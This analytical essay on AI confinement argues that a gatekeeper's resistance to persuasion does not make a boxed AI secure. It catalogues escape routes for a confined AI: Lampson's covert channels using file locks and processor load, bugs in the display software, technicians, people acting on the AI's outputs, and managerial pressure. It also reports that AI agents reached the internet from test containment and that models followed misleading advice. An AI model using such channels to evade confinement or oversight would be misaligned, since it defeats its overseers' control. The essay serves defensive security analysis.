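# Resistance to persuasion and overall security against a capable adversary

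## A confined AI, its gatekeeper and the ways out

AI confinement, often called boxing, means running an AI system on a computer that its operators have cut off from the outside world, so that people can use its answers without giving it the means to act. Researchers proposed it for systems that might be very capable and might have aims that conflict with human interests. Someone still has to read the answers, and the system is supposed to need permission from a person, called the gatekeeper, before it gains access to the outside world. Much of the debate about confinement has been about whether a clever enough machine could persuade a gatekeeper to give that permission.

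That argument tends to confuse two properties. Resistance to persuasion is a person's tendency not to let what others tell them move them towards what an adversary wants. Security is the protection of someone's interests against every route open to an adversary. The difference is easier to see outside computing, where a man who has never bought anything from a door-to-door salesman can still be burgled.

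### The isolated machine

Suppose a laboratory has trained an AI that it does not fully trust. The AI runs on one computer in a locked room, with no network cable and no wireless card. One employee, the gatekeeper, types questions and reads the replies. The laboratory's rules allow only her to connect the computer to anything else. She says that nothing the AI writes, whether arguments, pleas, flattery or threats, would persuade her to do so.

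The gatekeeper's claim isn't silly, and people have tested it in a role-play called the AI-box experiment. For now, this report assumes that her claim is true.

Her machine sits behind what engineers call an air gap. The glossary of the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2020), defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that are not physically connected and where any logical connection "is not automated". Data can still cross the gap if somebody carries it, and the gatekeeper is not the only person at the laboratory who might do so.

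It also depends on software, including an operating system, a program that passes her questions to the AI, and another that displays the replies. People wrote all of this code, with the usual mistakes, and it processes everything the AI outputs before she sees it.

Confinement also depends on people having secured the hardware. They must have removed the wireless card and correctly judged that no remaining part of the computer, including the power supply, fans, memory and screen cable, can carry a signal out of the room. The gatekeeper probably did not check this personally.

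Technicians also maintain the machine the AI runs on. They have keys, and they replace failed disks, install updates and take backups away. They may never talk to the AI, but they handle the machine more closely than the gatekeeper does.

The laboratory built the AI to be used, so other people act on its outputs. A chemist makes a compound it proposed, or a programmer copies its repair of a faulty program onto a networked computer. In neither case has anyone asked the gatekeeper to open anything. Armstrong and a co-author (2017) make the general point in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly boxed AI affects the world through its answers.

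Finally, the director who appointed the gatekeeper can replace her, or can change the rules because a competitor has just connected its own system and customers are leaving. And although only the gatekeeper has permission to connect the AI, anyone with a cable and a key to the room is able to do it.

### Adversary, threat model, channel, attack surface

In security engineering, an adversary is whoever the defenders want to hold back. Official definitions are mostly written with humans in mind. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first defines an adversary as a person, group, organisation or government that does harm or intends to. Its alternative definition, an entity "who works to defeat any protections afforded the information", easily covers an AI. The laboratory treats the AI in the locked room as an adversary because it cannot rule out that the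 AI's aims conflict with its own.

Hostile aims pose little threat without the capability to act on them. The IADC Lexicon's *Adversary* entry, which a drilling-industry association took from the US Department of Homeland Security, notes that an adversary may intend harm but lack the capability to do it. An AI that could only produce insults would be a poor test of anyone's resistance to persuasion. The adversary worth planning for is a capable agent that searches for ways to bring about an outcome against someone's interests and adapts to their defences. Human attackers already do this. CISA uses the term "advanced persistent threat" for attackers who pursue the same objectives repeatedly over a long period, and whose defining traits include adapting to defenders' resistance.

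A threat model is a statement of what the defenders are protecting, from whom, and what that adversary can do. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a guide for people who write internet standards, Rescorla and Korver (2003) concentrate on the capabilities that designers assume an attacker has. They say designers use a threat model to identify the threats that concern them and to put other threats explicitly out of scope. These exclusions are justified because nearly every system will fall to an attacker with enough dedication and resources, as Rescorla and Korver point out, and a designer who refuses to exclude anything will never be able to say what the design achieves.

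Rescorla and Korver's example is the threat model that internet engineers generally use. It assumes that the attacker has almost complete control of the network between two computers, and so can read, delete, alter and forge messages, but has not taken over either computer. They consider protection extraordinarily difficult once one of the computers has been taken over, although a good design can still limit the damage.

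The gatekeeper has a threat model too, even if she has never written it down. It assumes that she is protecting the machine's isolation from the AI, whose only capability is to put text on a screen in front of her. This model is clear and quite precise, but it omits the display program, the technicians, the chemist and the director. Omissions are legitimate, but Rescorla and Korver want them made explicitly, and she made hers by not thinking of these things. Her situation also differs from the one the internet engineers planned for, because her adversary is at one end of the connection.

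A channel is any route by which an adversary can affect what the defenders are protecting. The gatekeeper's conversation with the AI is a channel, and so is a bug in the display program, a disk in a technician's bag or a recipe in the chemist's hand. Money and other people can also be channels. The word is broader here than in ordinary speech, because a channel need not carry a message that anyone reads or understands.

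A system's attack surface is all the channels through which an adversary can attack it. NIST's *attack surface* entry describes it as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to "enter, cause an effect on, or extract data from" it. The definition depends on what the attacker can try, so it includes points the defenders haven't noticed. The gatekeeper knows one part of the surface well, the keyboard and the screen, and the laboratory's engineers could list a number of others. It is harder to say whether anyone could write out the complete list. That question came up in the first paper on the subject, long before any AI was capable enough to need confining.

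### Where the idea of confinement comes from

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers computers that ran several people's programs at once. A customer wants to use somebody else's program and has to give it private data to work on. Existing methods could stop the program from reading anything the customer had not offered, but not from passing on what it had received. Wrong results would at least show the customer that the program had done its job badly, whereas a leak of the data to the program's owner would generally leave no sign. Lampson gave the name "confinement problem" to the task of constraining a program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller.

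He then listed ways in which a program might leak data. It could store the data and return it when its owner next called the program, write it to a file in the owner's directory, or send the owner a message. It could also put the data in a temporary file for the owner to read before the system deleted it. Another route is the bill, since the owner has to receive a copy, and even a strictly standardised bill can carry a few bits, or a few tens of bits, in the amounts charged.

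Two of his examples, which he credits to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, need no file contents or messages. To prevent clashes, some systems stop one program from opening a file for reading while another has it open for writing. A confined program can therefore hold a file open to mean "one" and leave it closed to mean "zero", and an accomplice running at the same time can read the bit by checking whether its own attempt to open the file fails. Lampson's version uses three files. The sender uses the first for the bit and the second to signal that the bit is ready. The accomplice reads the bit and uses the third to acknowledge it. Both then reset their flags and repeat the process to send a stream of data.

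In the other example, the confined program alternates between heavy calculation and heavy use of the disk, and the accomplice watches how the computer's performance changes. The signal is noisy and may be very slow, but coding methods from information theory will get the data through reliably as long as the program has any effect on performance.

Lampson sorted these routes into storage that one program can write and another can read, legitimate channels such as the bill, and "covert channels", which nobody intended for carrying information at all. (Engineers now usually count the storage routes as covert too.)

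Total isolation, in which the confined program may call no other program, would stop these leaks. Lampson judged this "quite impractical", because it would rule out even routine dealings with the supervisor, the part of the system that shares out files and processor time, since these can leak data. His alternative was to confine every program that the confined one calls, unless the customer trusts it. The supervisor would have to be trusted, and to deserve that trust it would have to block every possible channel. The customer would specify in advance what the program may send through the bill and the workload, and the supervisor would enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or making pointless disk requests to mask the signal. Where that used too many resources, the customer could settle for a limit on how fast data leaks.

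All of this requires a list of the channels. Lampson thought their number "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and he argued that a trustworthy supervisor was possible. But he thought there was probably no rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He treated his examples as complete for the sake of argument, and acknowledged that they were only the ones he had been able to think of.

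Under Lampson's definition, a confined program may communicate only with its caller. Lampson had no reason to close that channel, because the customer wants the results and is in no danger from reading them. With a confined AI, the caller is the gatekeeper and the channel is their conversation. The gatekeeper has prepared for that one channel, but nearly all of Lampson's note is about the others.

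People who worried about advanced AI later took up Lampson's idea, but they feared the program itself rather than a dishonest outside owner for whom it leaked data. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge was already sceptical of confinement in 1993. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with limited data access to masters who thought a million times more slowly. He supposed that within some years of their own time, they could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. In 2012 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used Lampson's phrase in the title of a paper on the "artificial intelligence confinement problem".

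The same year, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined methods of controlling what it called an Oracle AI, which does nothing in the world except answer questions, and found that even so narrow a design presents considerable challenges. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) describes some of the human risks: people can fall into traps, give way to social engineering (being manipulated into handing over access), or come to depend on the machine. He still held that a confined AI is strictly safer than an unconfined one, and that its keepers can add many further layers of precaution. These positions are compatible because confinement can reduce risk without eliminating it.

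Most AI systems in use today run on computers with an internet connection, and many use tools to browse, run code, send email and change files in other people's accounts. As late as 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell still advised in his book *Human Compatible* that if superintelligence were known to be only a decade off, developers should build an oracle with no internet access and tightly limited answers, and leave general-purpose agents alone. Developers still build isolated environments for testing, and in 2026 several AI agents reached the internet from tests meant to contain them. Outside testing, the gatekeeper has a smaller role, as an employee who clicks "approve" before an agent takes some consequential step.

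The locked room is therefore a simplification that favours the defenders. It includes a physical barrier that most of them no longer have, and a single alert person whose only duty is to refuse. The example is useful because all its conditions favour the gatekeeper's claim. Suppose she is right that nothing the AI could say would ever get her to connect the machine. What could we then conclude about the safety of the gatekeeper herself, her colleagues or the people outside the building?

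## What resistance to persuasion is and what it protects

The gatekeeper says that nothing the AI writes could persuade her to connect the machine. People use the word "persuade" for several kinds of influence that call for different defences, so what she has ruled out depends on which kinds count. A simpler case helps to separate them. A property developer wants to buy a small house and needs the owner's signature on a contract of sale, but she doesn't want to sell.

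### Ways to get a signature

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing what a person believes or does, a definition meant to apply to conversations between people and AI models. This definition would also cover locking someone in a room, so it helps to add that persuasion is intentional and works on the target's thinking through communication.

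The developer might start with rational persuasion, offering the owner reasons and evidence she can examine. He gives her a surveyor's report on the cracked foundations and a builder's estimate for the repair, and says openly that he wants the house. She can hire her own surveyor. As Akbulut and colleagues define it, rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the target examines it.

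Manipulation gets around the target's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses. The developer calls late in the evening, when the owner is tired. He dwells on how ashamed her late husband would be of the roof, and he gives her until midnight so that she can't ring her solicitor. He may do all this without lying. If he also tells her that the council is about to demolish the street, knowing that it isn't, he is deceiving her. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation.

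Coercion changes what someone does by threats or by removing their options. Suppose the owner's son works for the developer, who says the son will lose his job unless she signs. She still thinks the sale is a bad idea, but she signs. A threat is also communication, and she thinks about it, so coercion can look like manipulation. The philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished the two by saying that manipulation, unlike coercion, "does not interfere with a person's options" but perverts the way the person decides. The developer's threat changes the owner's options, but she still reasons soundly when she gives in.

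Philosophers disagree about what all manipulation has in common. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough groups, and each has trouble with part of the developer's evening. If manipulation has to bypass reason by being hidden, then nagging doesn't qualify, because people notice it. Accounts based on trickery explain the demolition story and the misplaced shame, but not nagging, which needs no trick. Accounts based on pressure explain nagging well, though few of their supporters think all manipulation is pressure. These accounts also put manipulation on a scale with coercion at the far end, so a sulk, a withdrawn friendship and a lost job may differ only in degree.

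Noggle's own early account treats manipulation as a form of trickery. He described it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them, as when a belief is false or an emotion doesn't fit the situation. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) classes this approach as influencer-centered, meaning that the influencer's own view of those standards is what counts. On this view, the developer isn't manipulating the owner if he sincerely believes the demolition rumour he repeats to her. She still ends up with the same false belief and may sell her house because of it. Whether he believes the rumour therefore matters much less for protecting the owner than for blaming the developer.

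### Resistant to whom, about what, for how long

Resistance to persuasion has to hold against an adversary's good arguments as well as his tricks. One person's resistance can vary with who is persuading her, what the decision is about, and how long the pressure lasts. The owner may refuse the developer but give way to her sister. She may hold out over the house but buy a worthless warranty the same afternoon, or hold out for an evening but not for a year.

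Someone's resistance is therefore best stated as the probability that they stay unmoved by a particular persuader, on a particular topic, after a given amount of exposure. A person who says "Nobody could ever persuade me" is claiming that this probability stays close to one for any persuader and any length of exposure. Most people who say this are generalising from the persuaders they have met.

Exposure matters because small chances add up. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of holding out through a hundred of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Real attempts aren't independent, because the target may become warier and the persuader may learn which approach nearly worked.

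Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, measured something close to this at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. Phishing uses fraudulent messages to trick people into opening a harmful link or handing over a password. The hospital system sent its staff an imitation phishing email about once a month for eight months in 2023 and recorded who clicked on the link. The study covered 19,789 employees and ten different emails.

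Click rates varied widely by topic. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on an email about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. The share of employees who had clicked at least once also rose with exposure, from 9.7% in the first month to 56% by the end of the eighth month. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails in a row and clicked on the eighth.

Some employees were less likely to click than others. The study's counts imply that about 13% of all the emails sent drew a click. If everyone had been equally likely to click, nearly two thirds of the staff would have done so at least once, but the actual figure was somewhat lower. Still, several months without a click was weak evidence that an employee would not click on the next email, and these were standard lures from a commercial platform that did not tailor them to individuals.

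### Refusing, not listening and judging well

We can't tell why someone refused by watching them refuse. Suppose the owner promised her brother that she would never sell, and she keeps the promise even after the developer has convinced her that selling would be sensible. Her refusal doesn't depend on what she believes about the sale. This protects the signature very well, because the developer can't get it by winning the argument. Her other decisions are still exposed, though, because she promised only not to sell. If he convinces her that the house is dangerous, she may move out or let his contractors in. She will also keep refusing to sell if the foundations really are failing.

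She could also refuse to listen by not answering the door. An argument she never hears can't persuade her, so this works even against a persuader far more skilled than she is. But she would also miss the surveyor's report, which might have been correct. The gatekeeper can make only limited use of this defence because her job is to read the AI's answers.

Judging arguments well is the most attractive of these habits, since the owner can learn from what people tell her and reject what is false. But a good judge is persuaded by good arguments, and an adversary can supply them. The developer might tell her only truths she can check, but leave out the new railway station that will double the value of the house. She may then sign even if she reasons faultlessly from the facts she has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises this worry about advertising and food labels, which might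 manipulate people by including only some of the accurate information.

A person also has to act on their good judgement. Researchers can test this quite cleanly in AI agents by asking for the judgement and the action separately. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky et al., 2026) tested six AI models on tasks such as choosing the best of several online listings without falling for a scam. Another model advised them, and in some runs it had hidden instructions to mislead. The models succeeded about 70% of the time without advice, and misleading advice cut that by about 41 percentage points on average.

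Yet the models could distinguish bad advice from good. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal), every model rated the misleading advice below zero on average and the helpful advice above it. Models that did well without advice also did not reliably resist bad advice. The study used only 24 tasks, and its results may not apply to people, though most people have at some point accepted an offer they knew was poor.

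The gatekeeper mainly claims that she will refuse to connect the machine. That can be true even if the AI changes her mind about many other things.

### How much training helps

The hospital study was also a randomised experiment in training. Ho and colleagues compared five groups of just under 4,000 employees each. People in the control group who clicked on a link saw an ordinary error page. In the other four groups, a click led to a training page, which was either static or interactive and either generic or tailored to the email that contained the link.

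Training helped only slightly. Across all the emails, the trained groups' failure rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, and a trained employee's odds of clicking were 9.5% lower. Failure rates differed by 29 points between the weakest and the strongest email, so an attacker could gain far more by choosing the subject well than the hospital gained by training. Ho and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken the compulsory annual security course and whether they clicked.

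One reason is that most people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking afterwards than those who did not. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that people who finish a training page may simply be more careful, but they think some of the benefit is real, because people who finished a static page showed no such improvement. Each additional static session completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking, although only people who kept failing could take repeated sessions.

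Other large field studies have found similar results. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues followed about 14,000 employees of one organisation for 15 months. Among employees offered voluntary training, 801 clicked on two or more of the test emails, compared with 647 of those not offered it. In a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), trained employees improved slightly but did no better than colleagues who had only received an email warning them of the consequences of failing again. The training may have helped only by reminding employees that phishing exists.

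Some results are more encouraging. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists a 2017 field experiment in which Jensen and colleagues trained 355 students, faculty and staff at a university. Mindfulness training, which works on people's attention, made them less susceptible than either extra training in rules or no training. Laboratory studies have often found large benefits too, but with volunteers who spent several minutes on the material. Such gains can also fade. In the earlier work that Ho and colleagues review, improvements on security quizzes disappeared after one to five months.

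All this evidence comes from people who were busy with other work. The gatekeeper has one job, knows who the adversary is, and expects it to try to persuade her. She could well be much harder to persuade than a nurse reading email between patients. We can't tell how much harder from these studies, and we couldn't tell from a training certificate either.

### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

If there is a limit to what any persuader can do, a well-prepared person might be able to resist all of them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for something like a limit in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They reasoned that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning randomness that no skill can remove, and that humans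 already perform close to the limit. Whether the owner signs may depend on how she slept and what her sister said at breakfast. If no persuader can know or control such things, extra intelligence won't help much.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, replies that we can easily mistake a human limit for an irreducible one. In predicting protein structures, for example, humans levelled off at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The critique also lists the persuasion prediction among those that events have falsified or soon will. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, researchers reported in June 2026 that AI was more persuasive in conversation than the best-prepared experts they could recruit, and that training the humans did not appear to close the gap. This is evidence against the idea that skilled humans are near the ceiling, but it doesn't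 settle the narrower prediction, since people may resist much harder when the request would hurt them.

Another reason to doubt that the best human persuader marks the limit of persuasion is that different people are swayed by different persuaders. A system that could only imitate human persuaders, but could pick the right one for each target, would persuade more people than any one of the humans it copied.

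The prediction would not reassure the gatekeeper much even if it were correct, because it compares AI with trained humans, who already persuade people to hand over their savings. She needs evidence about how well she would resist the most persuasive of them.

A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's blog offered a different defence of their view. When people notice that someone is frustrating their goals, they work out what is happening and change how they think, which makes them harder to persuade. Those who expect much stronger persuaders answer that these changes may be predictable, and that an adversary can plan around stubbornness as it can around any other trait. They imagine an adversary that studies a mind as a security researcher studies software, looking for any way to get the result it wants, whether or not that involves winning an argument. For example, if the owner always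 does the opposite of what the developer recommends, he can get her to sell the house by advising her to keep it.

They also argue that when someone says nobody can persuade her, an adversary may want her to believe exactly that, since she will then talk to it for as long as she likes and see no need for other precautions. The adversary would have led her to that belief while she felt that she had shown her independence.

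The point about predictability applies to contrary people but not to a flat refusal. An adversary gains from predicting someone only if one of the predictable responses is useful to it. The developer could use her predictability if she always did the opposite of what he asked, but he gains nothing from knowing that she will never sign. He would have to find something else she does predictably that helps him.

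The point about confidence is not good evidence that an adversary is at work, because nearly every belief would suit some adversary with some plan. An adversary could equally want the owner to believe that she is easily led, so that she hands the decision to an adviser he has bribed. Even the belief that confidence is a trap would suit some adversary. If she dropped every belief that would suit an adversary, she would have no grounds left for preferring caution to confidence.

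I think a more modest version survives, and it doesn't need a hidden manipulator.

Suppose the gatekeeper estimates a one in a thousand chance that the AI will persuade her, and 10 million dollars of harm if it does. The expected loss is 10,000 dollars, so if a second lock, with a key held by a colleague, would prevent the harm, it is worth buying for any price below that. If she rounds the chance down to zero, the lock will not seem worth buying at any price.

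An AI that could never persuade her to connect the machine might still gain by encouraging her to treat her small chance of being persuaded as zero, perhaps by letting her win every argument. The laboratory would then go without a second lock, which would also have protected it against the technicians. She could be firm about not connecting the machine and still be easily persuaded that nobody could change her mind, because these are different topics. The calculation doesn't measure her chance of being persuaded, which may be tiny for some people. It shows only that the chance has to be extremely small before confidence justifies going without an inexpensive precaution.

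### What perfect resistance would secure

Suppose the owner's resistance is perfect, so that no persuader can move her towards what an adversary wants, on any topic or over any length of time. This would be very valuable, because the developer could not plant a false belief in her, exploit her grief or hurry her into a decision. If she signed voluntarily, it would not be because he had persuaded her.

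Even with perfect resistance to persuasion, she might misjudge the roof on her own, since resistance would only stop an adversary from adding to her mistakes. It could even preserve them if it led her to dismiss a true warning because it came from the developer who wanted her house. Resistance would also have to cover more than words, because the developer could mislead her about the foundations by blocking a drain so that the cellar floods.

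So perfect resistance would protect her beliefs, and therefore her voluntary decisions, from an adversary's influence. A signature she gives to save her son's job is not voluntary in this sense, and her resistance would not prevent the threat to his job. It also would not protect the house, except where the developer needs her free agreement to get it. He could forge her signature or go to the brother who holds her power of attorney.

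## What it means for a person's interests to be secure

Suppose a locksmith fits a new lock to the owner's front door and tells her the house is now secure. He is right if he means that a passing thief can't come in through that door and take her television. But a thief could still climb through the kitchen window, and another locksmith could pick the new lock in a minute. The lock also doesn't protect her ownership of the house, which the developer might take with a forged signature.

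The locksmith's claim is incomplete because whether a person is secure depends on which of her interests are at stake, who the adversary is, and which channels the adversary uses. He was thinking of her belongings, an opportunistic thief and the front door. If any one of these changes, his claim could be false.

### Filling in the three places

In *The concept of security*, Baldwin (1997) defined security as "a low probability of damage to acquired values". He wrote mainly about states but thought that most of his analysis also applied to individuals and families. On his account, the definition is complete once we specify whose security and which values we mean, so it covers earthquakes as well as enemies. But adversaries choose how to attack, so anyone claiming security against them also has to specify who they are and which channels the claim covers.

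Experts can disagree about whether something is secure because they start from different assumptions. *Security Science (SecSci)* (Pavlovic and Seidel, 2025) describes communication protocols that expert committees studied for years and agreed were secure. Once the protocols were in use, other experts found attacks on them. In most cases both the proof of security and the attack were logically sound, because the proof was about a model of the protocol and the attack used something the model left out.

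A claim with blanks is also hard to test. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) examine defences against inputs designed to make a machine learning system fail. They argue that without a threat model, claims about such defences are often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. If the locksmith means that nothing can get into the house, his claim is false because a bulldozer could. If he answers every burglary by saying that he didn't mean that kind, no burglary can prove him wrong. Once he fills in the blanks, a burglary through the window doesn't refute his claim, although it may show the owner that she bought the wrong protection.

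*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, likewise warns against comparing attack success rates across different threat models or objectives. If one thief in twenty gets past the lock and one forger in twenty gets past the land registry, her belongings and her ownership are not necessarily equally safe.

Defining a state's security as the protection of all its values against all threats does not help either. Baldwin points out that security would then mean almost the same as the state's general welfare. He also rejects the view that to be half secure is not to be secure at all, which he illustrates with a remark by the American general Jacob Devers. Nobody can achieve absolute security, and each further precaution uses money or time that could have gone elsewhere. A claim of security therefore needs a standard, such as a maximum acceptable loss.

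### Interests and how they are set back

The philosopher Joel Feinberg explained harm in terms of interests, an account he developed at length in *Harm to Others* (1984). In his earlier essay *Harm and Self-Interest*, he says that a person has an interest in something when she has a stake in it, so that she stands to gain or lose by what happens to it. Someone harms her by blocking or thwarting that interest. He admits that the definition is circular, since we need some idea of interests to know what counts as gain or loss, but he finds the comparison with a gambler's stake useful.

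Joel Feinberg distinguishes welfare interests from ulterior interests. Welfare interests are in things that most plans depend on, such as health and enough money. Ulterior interests are in long-term goals, such as raising a family or building a dream house. Wanting something badly isn't enough to create an interest. For example, a football fan who hasn't bet on the match may long for his team to win without having a stake in the result.

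A person can lose something she has a stake in without feeling any loss. Feinberg imagines a man who devotes thirty years to building an institution, which collapses in disgrace a month before his death. His friends hide the news, and he "dies contented". Feinberg thinks few people would deny that the collapse seriously harmed his interests. In another example, someone spreads lies about a man to people in a distant part of the country. Hundreds of them come to despise him, but he never finds out. People can also know about a loss and not mind it because they are placid or stoic.

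Feinberg explains that getting what we want differs from the pleasure of believing we have got it. We mostly direct our efforts at the world outside our heads, so he measures harm by what happens there. *The Meaning of ‘Security’*, a chapter on the concept in world politics, similarly defines security as "an objective condition of relative safety from harm". By this definition, the passengers on the *Titanic* were not secure, even though most of them felt secure.

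Not everyone accepts that unfelt losses are harms. Suppose the developer forges a deed that makes him the owner of the house, but lets the woman live there undisturbed. She dies believing that her niece will inherit it. According to Feinberg, he has harmed her, because she had a stake in her niece's future. Classical utilitarians count only experiences such as pleasure and suffering. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* explains that, in their view, an unfulfilled desire doesn't harm someone who will never learn of it, so the developer has harmed only the niece.

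Preference utilitarians, who count the fulfilment of desires, would side with Feinberg here. But if only desires count, an adversary can change what counts as a loss by changing what the victim wants. Over several years the developer might persuade the owner that she doesn't care about the house or who inherits it. If he then takes it, he frustrates none of her present desires. Feinberg's theory partly shares this problem, because he accepts that ulterior interests change when our wants do. He does think, though, that we have a stake in our health whether we want it or not.

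The value of resistance to persuasion depends on which view we take. If only desires count, resistance is especially valuable, because it stops the developer from rewriting the standard for judging whether he has harmed her. If only experiences count, there are fewer harms to protect her from, and an adversary who robs her but keeps her happily ignorant has not harmed her. But eviction, hunger and injury are painful experiences that hardly anyone wants, and a person can suffer all of them without changing her mind about anything. So on each of these views, resistance to persuasion is not enough to make her secure.

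### Average case and worst case

A system that copes well with accidents may do badly against an adversary. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. She attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his result differs from hers, he knows noise has corrupted something. The checksum is useless against Eve, who alters the message deliberately and can calculate a new checksum to match. To detect her changes, Alice and Bob need a code calculated with a secret key that Eve doesn't have.

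Noise very rarely changes a message and its checksum so that they still agree, but Eve can do it every time. To put the contrast formally, let L(e) be a person's loss if an event e happens, and p(e) the probability of that event. Reliability against chance depends on the average:

average loss = Σ p(e) × L(e)

The sum runs over all the events that might happen. A terrible event adds little to it if the event is sufficiently rare. Security depends on a maximum:

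worst-case loss = max L(a), for a in A

Here A is the set of actions available to the adversary over the channels in question, and L(a) is the expected loss if he takes action a. The formula no longer includes probabilities like p(e) because the adversary chooses the action. It covers all three places of the definition, since L depends on which interests we are protecting, and A depends on the adversary and the channels. The interests are secure to a chosen standard if the worst-case loss is no higher than that standard allows.

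Suppose the owner keeps 50,000 dollars in a safe that opens with her own four-digit code. The manufacturer has also given every safe of that model the same service code, which is printed in the service manual. A visitor who presses four digits at random has 2 chances in 10,000 of opening the safe, so the average loss per attempt is 10 dollars if he takes everything whenever it opens. An adversary who has read the manual can take all 50,000 dollars on the first attempt.

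Her own code would open the safe too, but it doesn't belong in A if the adversary has no way of learning it. Carlini and colleagues follow the usual practice in cryptography. They assume that the adversary knows how a defence works, and rely only on small secrets, which should be easy to replace and impossible to extract by probing the system. The owner can change her own code, and the safe can lock after a few wrong guesses. But she can't change the service code, and too many people know it.

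Averages are also much easier to measure than worst cases. Carlini and colleagues note that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average, but sampling can't establish the worst case. They imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an adversary who knows what triggers it can cause it at will.

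Yudkowsky, in *AI safety mindset*, contrasts bridge engineers, who need a design that stands up, with security engineers, who need a design that defeats every attack their opponents can think of. The failure of all the attacks so far doesn't prove that the next one will fail. He offers this as a metaphor, and it is a little unfair to bridge engineers, who also plan for extreme loads, though those loads aren't chosen to exploit a bridge's weakest point.

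Pavlovic and Seidel describe ordinary engineering as a promise that a system will work if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. In security, something in those surroundings is trying to make the assumptions false. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, an essay about AI training, adds that false assumptions become more dangerous as a system gets better at finding them. A reader pointed out in reply that a nuclear reactor built on a bad assumption can fail without understanding anything. But the reactor has to reach the dangerous condition by accident, while a capable adversary can look for it.

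The formula doesn't require malice. Lin and colleagues reserve "security" for deliberate attacks, and class harm from an AI's misaligned objectives as a safety problem. The AI in the locked room might not intend to harm anyone, but if it searches for ways to achieve its objectives and some of them harm people, the gatekeeper's laboratory still has to consider the maximum.

The maximum is only informative if A is realistic. Every threat model restricts the adversary, and analysts can easily choose restrictions that suit them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found this in research on image recognition. Many researchers assumed that an attacker would make only tiny changes to an image, often too small for people to notice. But people who illegally stream boxing matches get past automatic filters by cropping the picture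 or filming a television screen, and their viewers don't mind the visible changes. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that if an attacker has an easier way to reach his goal than causing the error under study, the study may be missing something important about security. Similarly, if a test lets the AI do nothing but talk to the gatekeeper, we can learn from it about the worst message the AI might send, but not about more harmful actions it might take outside the conversation.

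### Four combinations

Resistance to persuasion and security can each exist without the other. In the cases below, the interest is the person's life savings, and the adversary is a fraudster who can telephone his victims, bribe a junior bank clerk and forge documents.

| | Savings secure | Savings not secure |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm** | Anna hangs up on every caller. Her bank checks documents carefully, and no junior clerk can move her money. | Boris hangs up on every caller. The fraudster bribes a clerk at his bank, who empties the account overnight. |
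| **Persuadable** | Clara believes every caller. Her savings are in a trust, and only careful trustees can release them. | David believes every caller and can transfer all his savings by telephone. |

Boris judged the fraudster correctly and never agreed to anything. His firmness protected him on the telephone, but the theft happened another way. Clara is easy to fool, but she has no power to release the money. If the fraudster talks her into asking the trustees for it, they will refuse. Her security is limited, because he can still persuade her to hand over her monthly allowance. Her security also depends on the trustees being harder to deceive or bribe than she is.

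The table shows that neither property implies the other, but they can still be related in practice. Firm people probably lose less money to fraudsters on average. The connection depends on what a person's agreement can authorize. If Clara's agreement were enough to release the money, she would be in David's position.

### Judgement as an interest

Someone might object that this separates the two properties too sharply, because a person's judgement is itself one of her interests. Baldwin includes autonomy and psychological well-being among the values that security can protect. Feinberg discusses the theory that having our judgement sharpened and our character improved is in our interest, whether or not we want it. He thinks, however, that good character is directly in someone's interest only if she has a stake in it. But most people, including the owner, want to think for themselves, so their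 judgement counts as an interest on either theory.

The objection is correct. If the developer deceives her about the foundations, he has already set back one of her interests, even if she never sells. Resistance to persuasion makes her less likely to be deceived, so it is part of her security as well as a way to protect her other interests.

Resistance to persuasion is only one part of security. *The Meaning of 'Security'* warns against confusing security with any one way of providing it. Between the two world wars, European governments more or less equated security with defence against armed attack, when they would arguably have done better to stop Nazism from arising. The worst-case formula shows why success in one area doesn't establish overall security. If L covers both the owner's judgement and her house, eliminating the possible damage to her judgement leaves the maximum unchanged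 as long as the developer can still take the house.

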